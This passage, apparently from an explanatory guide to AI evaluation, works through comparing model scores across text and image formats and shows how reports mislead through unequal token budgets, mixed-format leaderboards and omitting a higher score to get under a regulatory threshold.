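The interval comes from the questions that each model solved in only one format. Model A solved 70 only from text and 30 only from images, while B solved 85 and 35. If the two models' changes are unrelated from question to question, the standard error of the change in A's lead is:

√((100 − 40²/1,000) + (120 − 50²/1,000)) / 1,000 ≈ 0.015

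The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and its whole 90 percent interval lies within the 5-point margin. The transcription scores are 1 point below the text scores, so misreading explains little of either model's loss.

The evaluator would judge the same data differently for another claim. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 78 percent, a threshold it set using text scores. Model A reaches the threshold on text but not on images, so the scores are not comparable for this decision. Two models are also too few to link the text and image scores reliably. If twenty models from several developers had all lost 4 or 5 points on images, the evaluator might be able to add about 4.5 points to each image score and call the results comparable after linking.

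### How a report can mislead

A developer announces that its new model scored 62 percent on a coding benchmark, 8 points more than the old one. In a footnote, the developer mentions that the new model had an "extended budget", which turns out to be 10 million tokens instead of the old model's 1 million. When an evaluator reruns the old model with 10 million tokens, it scores 60 percent, so the new model's lead at equal budgets is only 2 points. The developer should have put the budget beside each score and rerun the old model before announcing an improvement.

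A leaderboard can mislead readers if it ranks models by scores from different formats. For example, a leaderboard lists model C, which has only taken the text version of the chemistry benchmark and scored 78 percent, above model A, which scored 76 percent on the image version. But A scored 80 percent on the text version, so it did better than C in the only format both have taken. The leaderboard should have separate columns for text and images, and leave C's image score blank until someone tests C on images.

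**A developer omits the higher score from a threshold decision.** Model A's developer reports a score of 76 percent and concludes that the model is below the regulator's threshold of 78, without mentioning its text score of 80. The conclusion is wrong even though the 76 is accurate, because the threshold concerns the model's knowledge of chemistry, and someone who wants to misuse the model can type the questions. The developer should have reported both scores and used the text score for the decision. The regulator should specify the format before the test so that evaluators can't choose whichever score suits them.
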